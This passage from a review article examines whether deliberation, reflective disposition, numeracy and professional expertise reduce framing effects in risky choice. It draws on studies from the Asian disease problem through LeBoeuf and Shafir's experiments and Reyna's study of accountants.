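# Whether deliberation and reflection reduce susceptibility to framing effects

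## Framing effects and what reflection is expected to do about them

A framing effect is a change in judgment or choice caused by a change in wording that leaves the facts the same. People rate ground beef more highly when the label reads "75% lean" than when it reads "25% fat". They accept a medical treatment more readily when they hear that 80 percent of patients survive five years than when they hear that 20 percent die within five years. Both examples come from *Framing effects and rationality*, a review by the psychologists Sher and McKenzie.

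If wording sways people because they answer quickly and accept the description they are given, then people who slow down, habitually check their first impressions, or talk the matter over should be harder to sway. Psychologists and political scientists have tested each of these predictions, and their results conflict.

### The disease problem

The standard demonstration comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They gave short classroom questionnaires to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. One question asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted, and to choose between two programs. One group read the programs' outcomes described as lives saved, and another read them described as deaths.

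| Wording | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain (152 students) | A: 200 people will be saved. Chosen by 72% | B: 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that none are. Chosen by 28% |
| Loss (155 students) | C: 400 people will die. Chosen by 22% | D: 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do. Chosen by 78% |

Programs A and C are the same program, because if 200 of 600 people live, 400 die. B and D are the same gamble. Researchers usually measure the framing effect in a risky choice as the share of people choosing the gamble under loss wording minus the share choosing it under gain wording. Here that is 78 − 28 = 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

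Neither majority choice is odd on its own. A one-third chance of saving 600 people saves 200 on average, the same as the certain option, and a person may prefer certainty to risk. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, allows that preference or the opposite one, but it does not allow the preference to change when the same outcomes are described as deaths instead of lives saved. Under this requirement, which theorists call description invariance, the same options should produce the same preference however they are worded.

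Tversky and Kahneman explained the flip with prospect theory, their model of how people actually weigh risky options. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which the wording helps to set. "Saved" encourages readers to start from 600 dead and count the lives gained, while "die" encourages them to start from everyone alive and count the lives lost. The value function, which relates the size of a gain or loss to how much it matters, flattens with distance from the reference point. The first 200 lives saved therefore count for more than the next 200, and the same is true of deaths.

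*A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) gives the value curve that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, in which a gain of x has the value x^0.88 and a loss of x has the value −2.25 · x^0.88. Under gain wording, saving 200 lives for certain is worth 200^0.88, or about 106, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 600^0.88, or about 93, so the sure option is better. Under loss wording, 400 certain deaths are worth about −439 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is worth about −418, so the gamble is better. The multiplier of 2.25, which represents the greater weight people give to losses, applies to both options under loss wording and cancels out, so the reversal comes entirely from the bend in the curve. The full theory adds that people underweight moderate and high probabilities, which pushes choices further in the same direction.

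Taken literally, prospect theory implies that everyone should take the sure option under gain wording and gamble under loss wording. About a quarter of the students did otherwise. Kühberger points out that the theory lacks an error model, an account of how much people's choices should vary around its prediction. It therefore doesn't explain why some people go against the frame. One possible explanation is that they think harder.

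### The case for thinking harder

Dual-process theory divides thinking into fast, intuitive processing (System 1) and slow, deliberate processing (System 2). In *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025) describe and dispute the standard version, in which intuition produces a biased first answer that deliberation occasionally catches and suppresses. In the disease problem, the intuitive answer would be that saving people is good and condemning them is bad. Someone who deliberated after reading that 200 people will be saved would work out that 400 will die, and ask whether the sure option still appeals.

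If reflection reduces the framing effect, the effect should grow under time pressure and shrink when people have time to deliberate or are told to. It should also be smaller in people who tend to deliberate and in people who are good with numbers.

A weak point in the argument is that deliberation can only correct an inconsistency that a person has noticed. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that people facing a choice are normally unaware of other possible frames and of how those frames might change their preference. Another pair of problems in the same paper illustrates how much noticing matters. The 150 participants made two choices together and were told to look at both before answering. One choice was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Of the participants, 73 percent combined the sure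 gain with the risky loss, and only 3 percent did the reverse. Yet the reverse pair is strictly better, because it adds up to a 25 percent chance to win $250 and a 75 percent chance to lose $750, while the popular pair adds up to a 25 percent chance to win $240 and a 75 percent chance to lose $760. When 86 other people saw the sums already done, all of them chose the better pair.

Instructions to examine both choices did not stop people from choosing the inferior combination, and neither did real money, since 60 percent still chose it in a version with small actual payoffs. People avoided it when the description made the comparison obvious. The disease problem is harder still, because neither option is better and extra thought cannot identify a right answer. Even a person who sees both wordings and notices that their preferences conflict must decide which preference to drop, and Tversky and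 Kahneman thought people were often unsure how to do this. They doubted the assumption in rational choice theory that anyone who asks "What do I really want?" with enough care will arrive at consistent preferences.

### Equivalent words and competing considerations

The disease problem and the beef label are examples of equivalence framing, which describes the same facts in logically interchangeable words. Emphasis framing instead stresses one consideration over another. In an example Kühberger takes from the political scientist James Druckman, a speaker can present government help for the poor as a humanitarian act or as a matter of public spending. Both descriptions may be accurate, but neither implies the other. Kühberger cites a count of 380 framing papers from 1997 to 2007, of which about 60 percent used emphasis frames and about 20 percent used equivalence frames.

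The two kinds of framing effect call for different standards. Someone who rates the beef the same under either label looks consistent, because the labels state the same fact and a preference that changes with them seems to have no basis. Someone who becomes more supportive of poverty relief after hearing the humanitarian case may have learned or remembered a reason to support it, and deliberation is meant to let people change their minds for reasons. If reflection shrinks an emphasis effect, people may have recalled considerations that the speaker left out, which is a gain, or they may equally have defended what they already believed against a fair point. The size of the effect alone doesn't show which happened.

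### Whether equivalence framing is an error at all

Some researchers dispute that framing effects are irrational, even for equivalence framing. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that the right test is information equivalence, not logical equivalence. Two frames are information equivalent only when a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from the speaker's choice of wording. Speakers do not choose their wording at random, and if they say "lean" more often when beef is leaner than usual, the word is evidence about the beef.

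In one experiment, participants rolled a six-sided die with five sides of one color and one side of the other, then described the result. When six rolls gave three blacks and three whites, 83 percent of participants reported that black came up three times out of six if black was the rare color, but only 36 percent did so if black was the common color. Participants tended to name the color that had come up more often than expected. For a listener who hears the "black" description and has no idea which color was rare, Bayes' rule raises the probability that black was rare from 50 percent to 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70 percent, even though "three blacks out of six" and "three whites out of six" are logically equivalent.

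Listeners pick up on this. In another experiment, participants poured water from a full glass into an empty one, then were asked to place either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. They chose the glass that had started full more often when asked for a half-empty cup. Follow-up questionnaires indicated that they had not guessed the purpose of the study, so the inference seems to need no deliberate attention. In a framing experiment, the researcher assigns the wording at random, so participants can't validly infer anything from it. But if they do so out of a habit that serves them well in ordinary conversation, their mistake is different from careless thinking.

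The argument is strongest for simple labels such as "lean" and "fat". Sher and McKenzie say "we do not know" whether it extends to risky choices like the disease problem, but their preliminary evidence suggests it might. They gave people the full facts, asked which program they preferred, and then had them describe the options for a committee. Of those who preferred the sure option, 81 percent described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48 percent of those who preferred the gamble. Describing the sure option as "200 people will be saved" may therefore implicitly recommend it. However, participants tended to mention both lives saved and deaths when describing the gamble, whichever option they preferred. The finding therefore does not apply directly to the original problem, where each version describes both options in terms of lives saved or both in terms of deaths.

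*How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a different kind of sentence, such as "girls are just as good as boys at math", which declares equality while treating boys as the standard. Across two experiments with 1,593 participants, people who were better at detecting what such sentences imply were more likely to be swayed by them. Some people, however, noticed the sentence and discounted it. Among participants who did not name the sentence as an influence on their judgment, 77 percent said boys are naturally better at math when boys were the standard, compared with 35 percent when girls were. Among those who did name it, the shares were 51 and 29 percent.

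The psychologist David Mandel makes a narrower objection about how people read the numbers. According to the research-methods blog Data Colada, he holds that people take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200" and "400 people will die" to mean "at least 400". The sure option then saves 200 or more under the first wording and 200 or fewer under the second, so it is sensible to choose it in the first case and gamble in the second. Mandel predicted that adding the word "exactly" would remove the effect. In a 2014 experiment with a similar problem, he also asked participants how they had understood the number, and found the framing effect only among those who had read it as a minimum.

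Reyna and colleagues reply that people who interpret the two descriptions as equivalent still show the effect, and cite experiments from 2016 and 2021. Their own study tests this fairly directly. They told participants that every number was exact, so "$10 for sure" did not mean $9 or $11, and both accountants and students still chose differently under gain and loss wording. This is good evidence that the effect does not require the "at least" reading, though that reading could still enlarge the effect in the many experiments without such an instruction.

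In a 2001 experiment by Druckman, which Kühberger describes, the framing effect disappeared when the sure option stated both halves of the outcome, 200 saved and 400 dead. Each side can explain this result. Mandel can say that the full description removes the ambiguity, Sher and McKenzie can say that it removes the hint, and Reyna can say that it changes the gist, the simple meaning that people take from the numbers. The result also suggests that useful reflection on the disease problem would consist of supplying the half of the outcome that the wording leaves out. Thinking longer about "200 saved" gives a person no particular reason to do that, and a careful reader may infer more from the wording than a careless one.

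### What counts as reflection, and how to test it

Researchers have studied three things under the name of reflection. The first is a stable tendency to think things through. The second is effort that the experimenter induces, for instance by allowing more time or asking people to write down their reasons. The third is discussion with other people, which brings in their arguments and their ways of describing the issue along with any extra thought.

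Studies of reflective disposition, extra effort and discussion support different kinds of conclusions. Researchers cannot assign dispositions, so a study that finds reflective people less prone to framing cannot show whether the cause is reflection or something that accompanies it, such as education. They can assign extra effort at random, which allows a causal claim, though asking for effort may also steer what people think about. Discussion can prompt thinking and also provide new information, so it is difficult to determine which of the two caused an effect.

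Two of the three measures of disposition and skill that recur in this research are need for cognition and the cognitive reflection test (CRT). Need for cognition is a questionnaire score for how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking. Because it relies on self-report, it doesn't measure how well the person thinks. The CRT uses short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the respondent must find the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is five cents. In 35 studies with 3,428 respondents, mostly college students, a third solved none of the three original puzzles and 17 percent solved all three.

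Numeracy is skill in understanding and using numbers. The CRT's puzzles are arithmetic, so the test probably measures both numeracy and reflection, as Reyna and colleagues note. Numeracy does not always protect against framing effects, either. People rate a bet with a 7/36 chance of winning $9 and a 29/36 chance of losing five cents as more attractive than the same bet without the loss, apparently because $9 looks large beside five cents. More numerate people show this effect more strongly. Kühberger finds no consistent relationship between thinking styles and susceptibility to risky-choice framing, and only small effects of numeracy. In the experiments by Holmes and colleagues, neither need for cognition nor a version of the CRT predicted who went along with the implied stereotype.

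How an experiment presents its frames matters as much as the measure. In a between-participants test, each person sees only one description and the researcher compares groups, as Tversky and Kahneman did with the disease problem. This resembles ordinary life, where people usually see one wording at a time, but it cannot show which people would have switched. If the two 1981 groups were alike, the results imply that between 50 and 72 percent of students would have chosen the sure option under gain wording and the gamble under loss wording, and the data cannot narrow that range.

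In a within-participants test, each person sees both descriptions, so the same person can give inconsistent answers. But the second description may itself prompt reflection. A person who meets the same problem twice can subtract, see that the options match, and make the second answer consistent with the first. Reyna and colleagues call this censoring and recommend checking for it by comparing earlier problems with later ones. A small framing effect in such a test may show that people value consistency once they see the conflict, rather than that they resist a single frame. LeBoeuf and Shafir's experiments examine how reflective people behave under each design.

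### How large the effect usually is

The 50-point gap of 1981 is about twice what later research found. Kühberger's review gives three main benchmarks for problems modeled on the disease problem:

- An analysis of more than 40 studies found that 63 percent chose the sure gain and 41 percent the sure loss, a gap of 22 points.
- A 2022 project that varied the domain, the numbers, the probabilities and the layout found about 26 points on average.
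- A large replication project across many laboratories found a Cohen's d of 0.60 (the difference between two group averages in units of the standard deviation), and the result does not depend on which studies journals chose to publish.

Across the broader set of risky-choice studies, Cohen's d ranged from 0.16 to 0.91 depending on features such as the topic, how the study manipulated risk, and whether participants saw one frame or both. For attribute framing, which labels a single feature of one thing, as in the beef example, Kühberger knew of only one relevant meta-analysis. It covered food, and its average of 0.47 combined a strong effect on attitudes (0.82) with almost none on intentions (0.05). For messages that stress either the benefits of doing something or the drawbacks of not doing it, effects are around 0.10 and mostly not statistically significant.

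Suppose the average framing effect is 25 percentage points and a prompt to think carefully cuts it in half. A between-participants test of that prompt needs four groups, so that each wording is shown both with and without the prompt. With 100 people in each group, the standard error on the difference between the two framing effects is about 10 points, nearly as large as the 12.5-point reduction itself. Detecting the reduction four times out of five would take roughly 500 people per group, or 2,000 in all. A study with a few hundred participants could therefore easily miss a real benefit from reflection.

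## Reflective people shown one frame or both: the LeBoeuf and Shafir experiments

By the end of the 1990s many researchers believed that careful thought weakens framing effects, and some had built further studies on that belief. The evidence came from only a handful of experiments, most of which used one or two problems, and their results conflicted. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, tested the idea more thoroughly. In one experiment each person saw one of two descriptions of each problem, and in another each person saw both. Reflective people were less affected by framing than others only when they saw both descriptions.

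### A single description of each problem

In the single-description experiment, 365 Princeton undergraduates completed a one-hour booklet that mixed framing problems with unrelated tasks. Each student received a randomly chosen version of each problem. Half the students had to "briefly tell us the rationale" for every choice, while the rest only ticked an option. After the last problem, everyone filled in the need for cognition questionnaire, rating 18 statements from −4 to +4.

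| Problem | What the two versions changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disease (234 people) | Lives saved or deaths | 28% gambled under gain wording, 68% under loss wording |
| $400 for certain, or an even chance of $300 or $500 (333) | The starting sum, so that the same final amounts looked like gains or losses | 28% gambled when they saw gains, 57% when they saw losses |
| Cancer treatment (331) | Survival rates or mortality rates | 27% chose radiation over surgery given survival rates, 51% given mortality rates |
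| Theater ticket (230) | Having lost a $20 bill or a $20 ticket | 83% would buy a ticket after losing cash, 63% after losing a ticket |
| Election (363) | Which candidate stood for the status quo | 57% voted for Carl when he did, 39% when his opponent did |
| Cut in real wages (360) | A cut or a raise in nominal pay | Average fairness of 2.35 for the cut and 2.79 for the raise, on a four-point scale |
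| Tax treatment of children (173) | A benefit for having more children or a surcharge for having fewer | Most favored the poor under "benefit" and the rich under "surcharge" |

All seven problems produced a clear framing effect. LeBoeuf and Shafir acknowledge that the ticket and election problems are not pure cases of framing, because losing a ticket is a different event from losing cash. They included both because the problems are prominent in the framing literature and because they thought the differences mattered little to the choice.

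Neither a reflective disposition nor giving written reasons reduced the framing effects. LeBoeuf and Shafir ran 28 tests, four per problem, for interactions among wording, need for cognition and justification. The only significant result went against the hypothesis. In the cancer problem, the wording swayed the students who gave reasons but had no detectable influence on those who gave none. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results in 28 tests.

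LeBoeuf and Shafir also gave each student a framing score, the share of answers that went in the direction the wording favored. The average would be 0.50 if wording had no influence. It was 0.63, and the scores had a correlation of 0.02 with need for cognition. With 365 people, the margin of error on that correlation is about ±0.10, so the data are consistent with a small link but not a moderate one. The tests on single problems are much less sensitive. If reflective students had shown half the framing effect of the others on the disease problem, 20 points instead of 40, the test would have detected the difference only about 40% of the time.

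### Both descriptions

The two-description experiment answers the objection that the questionnaire behind these results might not measure anything relevant. LeBoeuf and Shafir gave 292 Princeton undergraduates both versions of the disease and election problems, in random order, about 50 minutes apart for the disease problem and about 25 for the election. The students did unrelated tasks in between, and the programs and candidates had new names the second time so that the names would not reveal the repetition.

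The first answers alone repeat the single-description experiment. On the disease problem, 25 percent gambled under gain wording and 57 percent under loss wording, a framing effect of 32 percentage points. In the election, 63 percent voted for Carl when he stood for the status quo and 47 percent when he did not. Again, people high and low in need for cognition were equally susceptible on both problems.

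The difference appeared when LeBoeuf and Shafir compared each person's two answers.

| Chose the same option both times | Low need for cognition | High need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Disease problem | 65% | 79% |
| Election problem | 56% | 68% |
| Both problems | 33% | 52% |

Scores on the same questionnaire therefore predicted whether a person's second answer matched the first, but not whether the wording influenced the first answer. The evidence that they predicted consistency is stronger for the disease problem than for the election. The table splits the sample at its median score. Across the full range of scores, students who answered the disease problem consistently averaged 21.7 on need for cognition, and inconsistent students averaged 12.6. For the election, the averages were 19.7 and 18.2, a difference that chance could easily produce.

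### Why one description gives a reflective person nothing to correct

A reflective student who reads only that 200 of 600 people will be saved has no other answer to compare with her own. When she reads fifty minutes later that 400 will die, she can remember choosing the sure option and see that gambling would contradict it. People who enjoy effortful thinking are more likely to notice the contradiction. But the simplest way to avoid it is to repeat the earlier answer, and the wording she read first influenced that answer. LeBoeuf and Shafir therefore call the consistency of reflective people "an artifact of sorts".

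In LeBoeuf and Shafir's data, people's first answers strongly influenced their second. On the disease problem, 28 percent of people changed their answer. About 21 percent of the whole sample switched with the wording, choosing the sure option under gain wording and the gamble under loss wording, and about 7 percent did the reverse. The framing effect across all answers was therefore 21 − 7 = 14 points. Since about equal numbers saw each version first, 14 is the average of the effects in first and second answers. First answers showed an effect of 32 points, so second answers must have shown about (2 × 14) − 32 = −4 points, or roughly none, as the influence of the earlier choice about canceled that of the new wording.

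This account predicts that reflective people will lose their advantage when the two versions are hard to connect. In 2002 the psychologist Irwin Levin and colleagues presented the two versions of several problems a week apart, and LeBoeuf and Shafir report that need for cognition no longer predicted consistency.

Research on intelligence shows a similar split. In 1998, Keith Stanovich and Richard West gave people both versions of framing problems and found that those with greater cognitive ability were more likely to avoid the framing effect. LeBoeuf and Shafir objected that this analysis covered only consistency between the two answers, and did not show whether ability protected anyone from the first version they saw. Stanovich and West's *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008) reported seven studies in which many thinking biases, including framing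 effects, were uncorrelated with cognitive ability. *What intelligence tests miss*, an article for the British Psychological Society, states that framing effects are largely independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version, which reconciles the two results. The samples came from universities, where ability varies less than in the general population, so the studies could have missed a link that exists more widely.

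### Studies that found reflective people harder to sway

LeBoeuf and Shafir were testing a belief that owed much to Smith and Levin's *Need for Cognition and Choice Framing Effects* (1996). Smith and Levin ran one experiment with a money problem and another with a medical problem. Each person saw only one version, and only people low in need for cognition showed a framing effect. This finding directly contradicts the Princeton results, because the participants had no second version to be consistent with.

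LeBoeuf and Shafir point out that the 1996 experiments had fewer participants than their own, and that the people high in need for cognition still leaned in the direction of the frame, though not significantly. A significant effect in one half of a sample and a nonsignificant one in the other does not alone show that the halves differ. Levin also co-authored the 2002 study that found no link between need for cognition and consistency across a week.

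Chatterjee, Heath and colleagues (2000) also found a positive result, but only under narrow conditions. In *The differential processing of price in gains and losses*, they described price changes in either dollars or percentages. In one experiment, people evaluated a loss paired with a gain. The description affected only people lower in need for cognition, and only when they judged the gain by itself, not the loss or the whole package. The researchers suggested that losses prompt even people who usually avoid mental effort to think more.

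*Decision framing* (Simon, Fagley and Halleran, 2004) is the most informative of the positive studies because it suggests that liking to think is not enough to remove the framing effect. In the first study, which had 206 participants, the effect disappeared only among those who were high in both need for cognition and mathematical skill. Asking people for a reason had no effect, as at Princeton. In the other study, 257 people faced framing problems, and some had to rewrite the options as they would describe them to a friend. The effect disappeared among people who were high in need for cognition and had done the rewriting.

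Both findings fit the earlier suggestion that reflection helps when people work out the half of the outcome that the frame leaves out. Mathematical skill makes it easy to get from 200 saved to 400 dead, and someone who restates the options for a friend may well include both numbers. People who like to think would be motivated to do this, and the skill or the rewriting would help them do it. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it directly.

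The groups that showed no framing effect were also small. If about half of the 206 people scored high on each measure, roughly 50 were high on both, or 25 per version of a problem. With so few people, an ordinary framing effect of 25 percentage points would fail to reach significance more than half the time. Simon and colleagues did find a significant interaction, which is better evidence than a missing effect in one subgroup. But the LeBoeuf and Shafir experiment, which included 28 tests, shows how easily an isolated interaction can appear, and the combination of traits that mattered in the 2004 study was more specific than the original hypothesis.

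Thinking may also sometimes make people more responsive to a frame. LeBoeuf and Shafir cite persuasion research in which arguments worded to match a person's mood, and health messages about what people stand to lose, worked better on people high in need for cognition. Carnevale et al. (2011) argue that a taste for effortful thinking should reduce biases that come from mental shortcuts but can worsen biases that come from effortful thinking itself, because dwelling on a misleading cue gives it more chances to influence judgment. They attribute framing effects to shortcuts, citing Smith and Levin. LeBoeuf and Shafir instead attribute them to "sincere attitudes rather than careless processing". If they are right, there is no particular reason to expect people high in need for cognition to be less susceptible to a single frame.

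### Small samples and noisy scores

Later researchers used more measures of thinking style and mostly found no link to framing. Mandel and Kapler (2018), in *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making*, tested 190 Canadian undergraduates and then 316 online workers. Each person made one choice about a $600 investment that had gone bad. The sure option was to "keep exactly one-third ($200)" in one version and to "lose exactly two-thirds ($400)" in the other, and the alternative was a gamble with the same average result. Participants then completed the CRT, the need for cognition scale, a self-rating of numeracy, and a scale of actively open-minded thinking, which measures willingness to consider evidence that contradicts one's own beliefs. The online workers also completed an old test of "right-brain" and "left-brain" preferences, because an earlier study had linked it to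 framing.

None of the measures reliably predicted who followed the frame. Among the undergraduates, CRT scores had a small correlation of 0.16 with following it. Mandel and Kapler describe this as the predicted direction, but under their scoring a positive correlation means that students with higher scores followed the frame more often. This is probably because the gain group, where following the frame was more common, happened to have higher CRT scores after random assignment. Once Mandel and Kapler allowed for this, the correlation was no longer significant.

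Their results also bear on Mandel's "at least" objection, because the framing effect persisted with the word "exactly", with a combined Cohen's d of 0.42 across the two experiments. Mandel found no effect in an earlier experiment that used "exactly", which they attribute to a sample of only 76 people in that condition.

Mandel and Kapler argue that a weak but real relationship between thinking style and framing would produce the mixed findings. If the true correlation were 0.10, a study of 200 people would have about a 30% chance of finding it significant, and a study would need nearly 800 people to have an 80% chance. Some studies would then report a link and others would not, without really contradicting each other. Mandel and Kapler also criticize the common practice of splitting people into high and low scorers at the median, which discards information and can occasionally create a significant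 result where none exists. Smith and Levin split people this way, as did LeBoeuf and Shafir for many of their tests, though the personal framing scores did not depend on it.

Mandel and Kapler's own scoring also has a drawback. They counted a choice as frame-consistent if the person took the sure option under gain wording or the gamble under loss wording, and 62 percent of the undergraduates did so. But someone who always prefers certainty will be scored as frame-consistent whenever chance assigns them the gain version. In this sample, 25 percent of those given gain wording gambled, and 51 percent of those given loss wording took the sure option. If the wording never has the reverse effect on anyone, 25 percent would gamble under either version, 51 percent would take the sure option under either, and only the remaining 24 percent would respond to the wording. The wording would then have swayed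 fewer than four in ten of the people scored as susceptible.

Misclassifying this many people can hide a real relationship. Under the same assumption, a true correlation of 0.30 between reflection and susceptibility would appear in the data as about 0.13, and a sample of 190 can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.20 or more. The null result is therefore evidence against a strong protective effect of thinking style, but not against a modest one.

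Asking each person many questions under both wordings should give a cleaner score. Wyszynski and Diederich (2023), in *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm*, did this with 43 students who each made 480 choices in a laboratory and 262 online participants who each made 80. Every gamble appeared once with gain wording and once with loss wording, mixed among variants with different diseases, numbers and probabilities. Participants also completed three thinking-style scales (enjoyment of analytical thinking, reliance on intuition, and actively open-minded thinking) and two risk-attitude scales.

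None of the five scales correlated with how often a person chose differently on matched problems. But that count also includes much inconsistency unrelated to framing. The online participants switched on 35 percent of matched pairs, while their framing effect was only 11 points, so they must have switched in the direction of the wording on about 23 percent of pairs and against it on about 12 percent, a third of all switches.

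Wyszynski and Diederich also tested whether scores on the scales predicted the size of the framing effect. Among the students, no thinking-style scale did. Among the online participants, the effect was larger in people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking and smaller in people who relied more on intuition, the opposite of what the reflection hypothesis predicts. Results for the risk scales were also inconsistent, with higher scorers showing a larger effect in the laboratory and a smaller one online. These results look more like unstable findings than evidence that reflection increases framing effects. People also had only one or three seconds per choice in the laboratory and five online, too little time for a habit of careful thinking to make much difference.

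### Consistency with whichever frame came first

The largest test of consistency comes from a 2021 poster by Lawson, Larrick and colleagues, *Framing, Fast and Slow*. They gave 1,846 people both versions of 12 problems in two sessions at least 24 hours apart. Some participants saw one version of every problem in each session, while others saw both versions side by side, with half of the problems in each session. In one problem, participants judged the healthiness of a man who loves desserts, described as getting either 80 percent of his calories from non-dessert foods or 20 percent from desserts. The researchers also made some people answer quickly and others slowly.

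Higher CRT and numeracy scores both predicted more consistent answers, even when people saw the two versions on different days. Slowing people down helped less. When the versions came on different days, slow responders were more consistent than fast ones, but no more consistent than people who answered at their own pace.

The link persisted overnight, which is hard to explain if reflective people are more consistent only because they notice the repetition. It also seems to conflict with the 2002 study, in which need for cognition was unrelated to consistency when the two versions were a week apart. However, the two studies used different measures, and someone good with numbers may convert both versions into the same quantities without remembering the earlier one. Careful people may also give fewer careless answers generally, which would make them more consistent on any repeated question.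 LeBoeuf and Shafir's data fit that possibility, since reflective students switched less often overall but, when they did switch, were about as likely as others to switch in the direction of the frame.

Lawson and colleagues also found some support for noticing, because the advantage of high CRT scorers grew when the two versions appeared side by side. The poster's text gives significance levels but no effect sizes, and with 1,846 people even a small advantage would be statistically significant. The problems also went beyond equivalence framing to include, for example, decoy effects, in which adding an inferior option changes people's choices. *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2020) is a large study of the same kinds of intervention, but it covers other biases, such as neglect of base rates.

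People in general were more consistent when they saw both versions side by side. In a separate study, the researchers put the gain and loss versions of a risky choice on the same page and varied which came first. When the gain version came first, more people chose the sure option in both versions. The researchers concluded that participants had anchored on the first frame they read and then made their other answer consistent with it. Seeing both descriptions did not appear to lead them to a preference independent of the framing.

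A group can choose consistently across both frames even when framing determines every choice. Suppose 100 people see both versions of the disease problem. Fifty read the gain version first, choose the sure option, and choose it again in the loss version. The other fifty read the loss version first, choose the gamble, and choose it again in the gain version. A within-participants test would find no framing effect, even though the version each person read first determined both of their choices. To show that reflection frees people from framing, an experiment would need to find that reflective people choose consistently and that their choices do not depend on which version they read first.

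## Experts and high scorers who are still framed: the accountants study

LeBoeuf and Shafir, and most of the researchers who followed them, studied students and online workers who differed in how much they liked to think. Reyna and colleagues studied accountants, who should be better at resisting framing because they calculate for a living. They recruited 259 certified public accountants at professional education sessions and compared them with 648 college students. Wording changed the accountants' choices as much as it changed the students'. The accountants had practiced for 11 years on average, mostly in audit and tax. Their degrees and licensing examination had tested their mathematics, and their training had covered expected utility theory, which requires the consistent preferences that framing effects violate.

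### One gain problem and one loss problem

Each participant faced the disease problem and a business problem about a company that might be fined $300,000 because its pollution controls no longer met the legal minimum. Under gain wording, participants chose between saving $100,000 of the fine for certain and a one-third chance of saving all of it. Under loss wording, they chose between a certain fine of $200,000 and a two-thirds chance of the full fine. Some participants read the disease problem as gains and the business problem as losses, and the rest read the reverse. Participants took the CRT at the end.

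| Chose the gamble | Gain wording | Loss wording | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 29.6% | 64.5% | 34.9 points |
| Accountants | 42.4% | 78.3% | 35.9 points |

The accountants gambled about 13 points more often than the students under either wording, but the framing effect was almost the same in both groups. It differed by 1 point, with a margin of error of about 9 points, so accountancy might reduce the effect by a few points but almost certainly doesn't halve it. Both groups' effects were larger than the 22 to 26 points typical for problems of this kind.

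Familiar subject matter did not help the accountants either. The framing effect was slightly smaller for the business problem than for the disease problem, but the difference was about the same for accountants and students. The accountants were also more confident in their choices, averaging 3.3 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.1 for the students.

Individual answers show the same pattern. About 47 percent of students and 44 percent of accountants took the sure option under gain wording and the gamble under loss wording, while only 12 and 8 percent did the reverse. A person can reasonably be cautious about lives and bold about money, so different choices on the two problems are not necessarily inconsistent. But Reyna and colleagues paired each wording with each topic, so preferences tied to a topic would largely cancel out and could not produce such a lopsided result.

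### The framing effect at each test score

If reflection corrected the first response to a frame, the effect should shrink as CRT scores rise. Among the students it grew.

| Puzzles solved | Students: gain / loss | Students' framing effect | Accountants: gain / loss | Accountants' framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.7% / 52.3% | 18.6 points | 47.5% / 80.4% | 32.9 points |
| 1 | 29.7% / 67.9% | 38.2 points | 48.2% / 78.5% | 30.3 points |
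| 2 | 30.3% / 65.8% | 35.5 points | 24.9% / 81.2% | 56.3 points |
| 3 | 24.5% / 68.1% | 43.6 points | 49.6% / 74.5% | 24.9 points |

The students' framing effect rose by 25 points from the lowest score to the highest, more than chance would readily produce. Most of that rise was between students who solved no puzzles and those who solved at least one. The effects among students who solved one, two and three puzzles were 38, 36 and 44 points, and these differences could be due to chance.

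Among the accountants, the framing effect did not rise or fall steadily with CRT score. It was largest for those who solved two puzzles and smallest for those who solved all three. Each score group contains only about 50 to 80 accountants, so each figure has a margin of error of 15 to 18 points. Across both samples, the link between CRT score and framing narrowly missed significance for choices (p = 0.062), but was significant when the researchers weighted each choice by how strongly the person preferred it (p = 0.029). High scorers were still clearly susceptible to framing in both samples, but only one sample provides evidence that they are *more* susceptible than lower scorers.

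Careless answering may explain why the framing effect rose with the students' puzzle scores. Someone who rushes through a questionnaire will probably get the puzzles wrong and may also pick options at random, which shrinks the measured effect. But for carelessness to account for the whole gap between 43.6 and 18.6 points, about 57 percent of the students who solved no puzzles would have had to choose at random. Carelessness probably contributed to the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it.

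### Some or none

Reyna expected accountants to show the effect because of fuzzy-trace theory, which she has developed since the 1990s. According to the theory, people form several mental representations of the same information at once. One is exact, called the verbatim representation, and the others are increasingly simple gists, which keep the meaning and drop the detail. Three representations matter in the disease problem.

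| Representation | Gain wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim: exact numbers | 200 saved, or 1/3 × 600 = 200 saved on average. Favors neither | 400 die, or 2/3 × 600 = 400 die on average. Favors neither |
| Ordinal gist: more or less | Fewer saved with a higher chance, or more saved with a lower chance. Favors neither | Fewer deaths with a higher chance, or more deaths with a lower chance. Favors neither |
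| Categorical gist: some or none | Some saved, or else some saved or none saved. Favors the sure option | Some die, or else some die or none die. Favors the gamble |

Only the categorical gist separates the options. People then apply a simple value to it: saving some lives is better than saving none, and no deaths are better than some deaths. Under both wordings, the gamble ends with either everyone living or everyone dying. Gain wording expresses the bad outcome as a zero ("no one saved"), and loss wording expresses the good outcome as a zero ("no one dies"). A person who looks for the zero will therefore avoid the gamble under gain wording and choose it under loss wording.

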